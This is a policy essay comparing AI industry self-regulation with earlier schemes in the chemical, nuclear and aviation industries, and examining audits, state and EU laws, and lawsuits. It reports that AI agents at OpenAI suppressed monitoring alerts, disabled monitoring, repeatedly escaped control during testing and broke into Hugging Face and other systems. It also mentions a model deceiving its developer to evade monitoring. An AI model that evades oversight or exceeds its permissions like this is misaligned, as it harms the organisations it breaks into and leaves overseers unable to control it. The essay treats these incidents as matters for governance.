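In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry feared strict new laws, and in 1988 its main association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies had to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and transport. At first they assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel anyone for falling behind.

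In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They used the toxic emissions that American plants were required to report for 1987 to 1996, weighted by how poisonous each chemical is. They compared each plant's emissions with an estimate for a typical plant of the same size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

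Members could still truthfully report progress while falling further behind similar plants. Suppose a member's plant cuts its emissions from 120 tonnes to 90, while a typical plant of its kind goes from 100 to 70. The member has cut its emissions by a quarter, but they have gone from 20 per cent above the typical plant's to 29 per cent above. An AI company that compares each new model only with its own previous one can likewise appear to be making progress while falling behind other companies.

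Companies choose whether to join, which complicates the comparison, because a dirty company might have fallen behind with or without the programme. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this by using influences that made a company more likely to join but should not have directly affected a plant's pollution. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase was equal to more than three years of progress.

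The same two economists found the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Both results depend on their method having removed the effect of companies choosing to join. If it did, a likely explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own staff, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from a slow leak. An AI association might similarly do better at protecting model weights than at preventing misuse.

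In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one chemical company tended to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after Responsible Care began. Investors seem to have believed that the programme distinguished its members from other chemical companies, although the studies of emissions gave them little reason to. By reassuring outsiders, such a programme can therefore weaken the pressure that led companies to create it.

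The association later required outside certification, which shows that it recognised the weakness of letting companies grade themselves. The early results come from the version without this requirement, and that version is the closest to today's AI pledges.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and all of them joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title fits the companies' position, because one bad accident might turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country, however well its owner ran it.

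About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant. They watch people work, interview them and inspect equipment, then grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual meeting, INPO's president tells the chief executives how each plant did. Rees found that executives who were used to being admired hated to look bad in front of each other.

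Poor grades also cost money, because the companies own a mutual insurer that has used INPO's grades in setting premiums. The insurer also requires its customers to belong to INPO, and a federal rule requires reactor owners to carry more than $1 billion of insurance for cleaning up a damaged site. If INPO expelled an owner, the owner could lose its insurance and then its legal right to run the reactor. INPO can therefore threaten a company's business even though it has no legal power itself.

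Another law gives each company a direct financial interest in how carefully the others work. If an accident costs more than the reactor owner's basic liability insurance covers, every other owner has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, the total could reach some $15 billion.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the board of the company that owned the plant, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees calls the NRC the "gorilla in the closet". INPO could do most of the persuading because everybody knew the NRC would step in if it failed.

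Safety improved greatly in these years. A typical American reactor made about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. INPO's contribution can't be measured, because the NRC tightened its rules at the same time and every company had joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison.

INPO also keeps its reports on individual plants confidential. Staff speak more freely when their words won't be published, but the public can't tell how well the inspectors do their job. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed it in time.

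### Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX

A regulator doesn't help much if it leaves the important judgements to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new type of American airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work on its behalf. This extreme form of co-regulation usually works well, and flying on an American airline is very safe.

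The FAA at first made Boeing responsible for about a third of the plans for showing that the 737 MAX met the rules. By late 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 plans (87 per cent), according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing was hurrying at the time to compete with a new Airbus aircraft.

One new software system, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. Boeing first designed MCAS to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Many FAA specialists did not learn of the change. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly if that sensor was wrong. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

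Boeing's own employees checked the aircraft for the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey published by a House committee, 39 per cent of them reported perceiving possible undue pressure. The FAA made its own mistake after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying, with a warning to pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act for it.

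The FAA had all the legal powers it needed, but it lacked complete information about the design and relied too heavily on Boeing's judgement. A future AI regulator could have the right to block a release and still be in the same position if developers' own staff wrote the safety case and a small agency had the resources to check only a few pages of it.

### How AI compares

| Body | Must companies join? | Who inspects them? | Strongest penalty | Government role |
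|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Nobody | None announced | None |
| Chinese safety commitments | No | Each company tests itself | None in the text | Ministries guide the alliance |
| Planned AI standards authority | Undecided | Certified auditors, perhaps its own testers | Undecided | None planned |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Only to stay in the association | Each company assessed itself | Expulsion, which it did not use | Ordinary pollution law |
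| INPO | In practice, yes | INPO staff and other companies' engineers | Dearer insurance, or none | NRC can close a plant |
| FINRA | Yes, by law | FINRA's examiners | Fines and expulsion | SEC approves rules and hears appeals |

The last two bodies have real power over their members because a company can't stay in business without them. Responsible Care also shows that a frightening accident is not enough to produce careful supervision, because the chemical industry still lacked it after the Bhopal disaster.

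AI companies share only some of the consequences of one another's failures. Amodei wants every frontier developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been its own, and a disaster that killed many people would probably bring strict laws for all of them. But after a smaller failure at OpenAI, customers can move to Anthropic or Google. Nuclear companies in 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by helping one in Pennsylvania. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and each can gain from another's embarrassment. They also disagree about whether there is much to fear. Huang, for example, called the September warnings irresponsible.

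A law could make developers share more of the losses from each other's disasters. Suppose each of six developers had to contribute $5 billion after a disaster at any of them, and one had a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. That company would cost each of its rivals an average of $100 million a year, which would give them a strong reason to demand to inspect its controls. The same money would pay for more than 280 inspectors at $350,000 each, the think tank IFP's estimate for technical employees at the federal centre.

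Peer inspection is possible but awkward. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published what they found, and Musk has proposed that American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Rivals can run such tests through the interface customers use. They can't easily spend two weeks inside a competitor's research department, as INPO's teams do at the sites they inspect, because they would learn its best ideas and perhaps its launch dates, which would raise antitrust concerns. Inspectors employed by the standards authority would be safer, especially if they could not take a job with a member for a year or two afterwards.

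Expulsion is the hardest feature to copy, since no American law makes a developer carry the kind of insurance that gives INPO its power. Hassabis proposed making approval a condition of selling in the United States, which only a government can impose. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that he gave foreign developers no other reason to take part. The companies could try to punish an expelled developer themselves, for example by agreeing not to sell it chips or computing power, but competitors who jointly cut off a rival risk an antitrust case that they might well lose. Large customers such as banks, hospitals and governments have a simpler option, because each can decide by itself to buy only from certified developers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, a project to write specifications that outside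 assessors can use to check whether a product meets a standard. Buyers would need something like this for a certificate to mean the same thing for every developer.

The older schemes also had their regulator first. Congress created the SEC in 1934 and authorised brokers to regulate themselves under it four years later. The NRC was already licensing reactors when INPO opened. In 2026 the White House asked AI companies to settle their standards before the government went further. This could produce a good set of rules, which would save a later regulator a lot of work. Until there is a regulator, a company that finds the rules too expensive can leave the scheme, and the remaining members will have to compete with it.

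## What can auditors, laws and courts add to self-regulation?

A company can leave an industry scheme if it dislikes the rules, but it must still obey the law. The European Union and California already have binding rules for frontier models, and New York's are due to take effect in January 2027. California has also sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

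| Outside check | What it supplies | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | A test of whether the company follows its own rules | The standard and the release |
| Adequacy assessment | A judgement on whether those rules are good enough | The release, unless a law says otherwise |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports and fines | The standard, the tests and the release |
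| EU AI Act | A broad standard, official monitoring, fines and recalls | Detailed rules and most tests |
| Lawsuits | Evidence, penalties and court orders | Everything, until somebody sues |
| Insurance | A price on some kinds of risk | Whether to buy cover on those terms |

### What an auditor needs

The accord calls for outside assessments but doesn't define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Desai heads Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would profit from rules that favoured accredited assessors, but the criticism is still correct. A signatory could keep its promise either by giving a team of specialists six months with its logs or by paying for a two-week review of its paperwork.

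An auditor needs access to a developer's systems as well as its documents. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor who read only the list of alerts would miss such cases. The auditor would have to compare the alerts with raw network records, or let a test agent misbehave and see whether anyone noticed.

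The auditor also needs criteria for a pass, written before the work starts. Accountants have detailed rules on what a company may count as revenue, but there are no agreed rules on how quickly a developer should spot an escaped agent. Vague criteria let the client dispute every finding, while very specific ones can lead to what Schuett and colleagues call a box-ticking attitude. A hurried customer may also misread the audit's scope and take a favourable report on how a developer stores its model weights as an endorsement of the whole product, although the report provides no evidence about biological misuse. Desai wants reports to state what the assessor left out.

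An auditor should have no stake in the result. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for advising it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of advice to the companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect auditors. The accord has no equivalent of either measure.

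The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would fill some of these gaps. It would give auditors timely access to records, staff and systems. It would bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving an auditor's report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and justify the redactions, whereas under the accord the findings go to the company's board.

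But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, and auditors would have few potential customers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier labs, so an auditor who annoys one could lose about a fifth of the market. Khan suggests that with so few companies to assess, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random. If a developer can't choose its assessor, an assessor has much less to gain from a reputation for leniency.

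### Good rules and kept rules

An audit can find that a company kept all its rules even though the rules were poor. Khan makes this objection to the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The proposal's yearly audit would test whether a developer had followed its own framework, but not whether the developer's public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Such an audit would still have a good chance of catching a company that promised to monitor every test and then ran one with the monitors off.

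The FRONTIER bill treats compliance and adequacy separately. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of compliance. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, would also need a licensed assessor to judge at least every six months whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The assessor would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see an unfavourable draft first and ask for changes. The government could revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved proved poorly protected, unless the assessor had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it.

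The bill's definition of adequate safeguards is debatable. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $50 billion, so on a simple reading the safeguards are adequate. Many people would refuse that risk, especially if the benefits went mainly to others. An assessor could be more cautious, but the developer would probably supply most of the figures on benefits.

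Licensed assessors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, a small firm might refuse to assess a model that could do billions of dollars of damage. But accountants are careful partly because they fear being sued, and under the bill the fear of losing their licence would have to keep assessors careful instead.

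### Certificates from a chip

Software can do some of the checking. In remote attestation, a chip calculates a fingerprint of the program it is running and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. A customer can compare it with the one an auditor recorded when testing the model. If the supplier of a brake inspection camera replaced the tested model with a cheaper one, the fingerprints would no longer match.

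The signature adds nothing to the supplier's word, however, if the supplier controls both the key and the list of approved fingerprints. It could sign a false statement or add the cheaper model to the list. An independent certifier would have to test the model, keep the list, and make sure that the supplier could not use the key to sign false statements. Even then, a match would show only that the tested model was running, and the customer would depend on the test for evidence that the model was safe.

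*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already run commercially, but Ansari found that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capability. A dishonest company could subvert an attestation or lie about which model it was running. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement (a second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five), but the main point doesn't depend on the exact scores. This technology can make an honest company's claims easier to check, but it isn't much use against a dishonest company unless an outsider is involved.

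### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report on each new frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

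A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which go up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office to oversee developers and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated its removal from the final law, so neither state can use these laws to stop a release.

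SB 53 makes companies' voluntary promises legally binding without specifying what they must promise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." This makes the law flexible, and no official has to know how to test a frontier model. But it also favours companies that promise very little, because it is hard to show that a developer has broken a vague framework.

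In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework the law requires and promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times. Forlini found no tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6's preview, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did assess these models under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies.

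If a court agreed with the Midas Project, the fine would depend on how the court counted violations. Counting each of the three reports as one violation would allow a fine of up to $3 million. If the court instead counted each of the four tiers missing from each report, there would be 12 violations and a fine of up to $12 million. OpenAI could easily afford either, but a ruling would establish that every developer has to do what its framework describes.

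California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack.

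The FRONTIER bill would require companies to report any loss of control within 72 hours. If the agent movements that OpenAI staff discovered on 27 June amounted to a loss of control, the company would have had to tell the government by 30 June, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the bill's definitions don't explain what "loss of control" means, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting would probably argue that its agents' movements didn't qualify.

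All these laws could also miss some capable models because they use training compute to decide which models to cover. In Ansari's example, an ability normally takes 10²⁶ operations of training, but a model trained with only 10²⁴ might achieve it by making many attempts at each question or reasoning for longer. That model would be far below the American thresholds.

### Can a fine pay for a safeguard?

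A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the fine, is greater than the saving from breaking the rule. Suppose a developer would save $10 million by leaving out a monitoring system that it promised in its own framework, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that officials will find out. The table uses the maximum fine under each law for a 200-day breach by a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion.

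| Law | Maximum fine | Average cost at 20 per cent | Does it exceed the $10 million saved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | No |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | No |
| FRONTIER bill, 200 days | $200 million | $40 million | Yes |
| EU AI Act, 3 per cent of turnover | $600 million | $120 million | Yes |

The FRONTIER bill works well in this example because it counts each day of a continuing violation separately. After 50 days, the average fine equals the saving, so the company has a reason to stop early. Under SB 53, if the whole breach counts as one violation, the company has no such reason to stop, even if the breach lasts a year.

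Courts rarely impose the maximum, so the table makes all four laws look stronger than they are. But it leaves out the customers, staff and investors a company might lose after a public finding that it broke its word. Losing them could cost a developer about to sell shares far more than $1 million.

If auditors and protected whistleblowers raised the chance of detection from 20 to 80 per cent, the fine needed to deter this company would fall from $50 million to $12.5 million. Audits therefore make fines more effective, and a state that can't pass larger fines can still strengthen deterrence by making violations harder to hide.

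### The EU AI Act

Europe's AI Act goes further than either state law. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect their weights and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict or recall it, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

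A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Its safety chapter calls for a safety framework, a report to the Commission on each model and, in most cases, some independent external evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements and may face more questions about how it does so.

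This is co-regulation. A developer still chooses many of its own thresholds, as in California, but a European official can object that they are too weak. It is unclear how often officials will object, since the Commission has had its full powers for only four months and has few specialists compared with the companies it supervises.

The Act also has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, which rely largely on self-assessment. A company that sells AI as a safety component for an electricity or water network, for example, will check its own system against the requirements and declare that it complies. Outside assessment is mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed it under other laws. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but that year's amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into machines and other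 regulated products apply from August 2028.

The delay is understandable because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. But it means the part of the Act most relevant to factories and infrastructure will take effect after many plants have installed their AI systems, when changes will be more expensive.

### What the companies propose

Most of the big American developers accept that some law is coming, but they disagree about who should decide on releases. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of five companies.

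| Company | Before a release | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests models and can block one that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
| OpenAI | The federal testing centre evaluates models | Independent audits |
| Google | The developer certifies its own model to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Yearly, at first on whether the company followed its own process |
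| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator licenses the model | Outside testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | No review; officials get partly trained models and technical staff during training | None mentioned |

Of the five plans, Anthropic's is the only recent one that clearly moves the release decision out of the company. It would prevent a developer from selling a model that officials had found dangerous, but a badly run agency could also block safe models or give in to political pressure.

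OpenAI's plan would make the evaluation compulsory, but Khan points out that the evaluator could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. An underfunded testing centre would therefore not delay any releases. The plan would also override state laws, and Khan warns against doing this before the federal methods and assessors exist. Otherwise, SB 53 could be overridden years before anything replaced it.

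Google's Federal AI Regulation Organization would resemble the European system of self-declaration for machines, but there is often no agreed test of a frontier model that an inspector could repeat. Self-certification would at least produce a signed statement, which could make it easier to punish a company for lying.

Mark Zuckerberg rejects pre-release review because he argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. Meta's alternative would let officials see models that are still in development, like those behind the attack on Hugging Face, which is a clear advantage over the other options. But a partly trained model may lack abilities that the finished one has, and officials could learn a great deal from Meta's engineers without having any power to act on what they learn.

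The FRONTIER bill is closer to Anthropic's position than to Meta's. It would not require routine approval of each model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to describe the danger in the order and state what would end the suspension, and a final order would include a written explanation of the facts behind it. OpenAI had none of these protections when informal pressure delayed GPT-5.6, so even a developer that dislikes regulation might prefer the bill.

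### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Courts can apply laws that long predate AI agents. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the legal theory rests on two California laws. The state's computer crime law forbids knowingly entering a computer system, or causing someone to enter it, without permission. A newer law, in force since January, stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

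The newer law removes an excuse but doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, so the warnings in May and June matter a lot. If staff knew that agents were reaching the internet without permission and let the tests run, a judge might consider that enough, or might require knowledge of the attack itself. The nonprofit also has to show that it is entitled to sue over a break-in at another company. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

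The state's case is more threatening. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The cover page cites laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53.

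The investigation has already produced information that voluntary disclosure did not. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 such incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint names other targets, including the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, and that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems.

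Even a subpoena does not guarantee full disclosure. The complaint describes OpenAI's response as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents, and accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. But OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. It also objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. Even if that is true, it is a better reason to investigate the other labs than to drop the case. Bonta's office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law when it announced the subpoena.

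The maximum penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. California can seek up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has sued both OpenAI's company and its foundation. If the court counted 80 incidents as the violations, the maximum would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000. If it instead counted each user who relied on a misleading statement, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion. The court could choose a much lower amount in either case.

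A court order may matter more than the money. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, which could mean safer test environments and perhaps regular reports to the court. The judge would then have to set a safety standard and monitor compliance, which judges are poorly equipped to do. The order would also bind only OpenAI.

### Insurance

An insurer can reward a careful company with a lower price before any accident happens. If a company's AI system has a 2 per cent chance each year of making an error that costs the company $10 million, the average annual loss is $200,000, and an insurer would charge somewhat more than that. If audited systems failed half as often, the insurer could charge $100,000 less, which might cover the cost of the audit. Desai describes a new service that combines an established type of security audit with certification of AI agents, including new tests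 every quarter. An insurer could use results like these to set its prices.

AI is difficult to insure in the ordinary way because many customers use the same model. If 1,000 companies buy the policy in the example and their systems fail independently, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, costing $200 million. If a faulty update makes all 1,000 systems fail together, claims would cost $10 billion. Several large insurers responded in late 2025 by asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI from certain business policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover.

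Insurance exclusions can make companies more careful, because they have to pay for their own mistakes. But a small company may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim, and may then be unable to pay its victims. Specialist AI policies exist, but their limits are far below the cost of a catastrophe. Insurance is therefore most promising for failures that are common enough for insurers to count, such as a factory camera that passes bad parts.

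### Cost, capture and speed

Desai warns that an assurance process could be too expensive for small firms. The FRONTIER bill avoids much of this problem by requiring yearly audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. If each audit cost $5 million, three would add at most 1.5 per cent to that spending. Smaller developers of frontier models would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but these duties cost much less.

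Khan worries that audits and evaluations act as a "tollbooth" when a growing company crosses the threshold. The bill gives a newly large developer 90 days to comply. That is short for a start-up that has never had an auditor, and a longer transition for first-time audits would reduce safety only slightly.

Large companies may also capture the people who check them. Khan points out that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company involved. Public consultation before rule changes and a ban on officials and assessors moving straight to jobs at developers would reduce this danger but not remove it. The same is true of the yearly report to Congress that the FRONTIER bill would require on whether assessors are still independent of the industry.

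Speed is harder to deal with. A licensed assessor might examine a developer in January and again in July, and the developer could release several models in between. The bill would require an extra report within seven days if the assessor decided that new information invalidated an earlier approval. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the assessor another seven to judge the response. Three weeks is quick for a regulator, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about two and a half days. Only automatic monitors and staff with the authority to stop a test can act that fast, so outside supervisors have to make sure that a developer has both before an attack begins.
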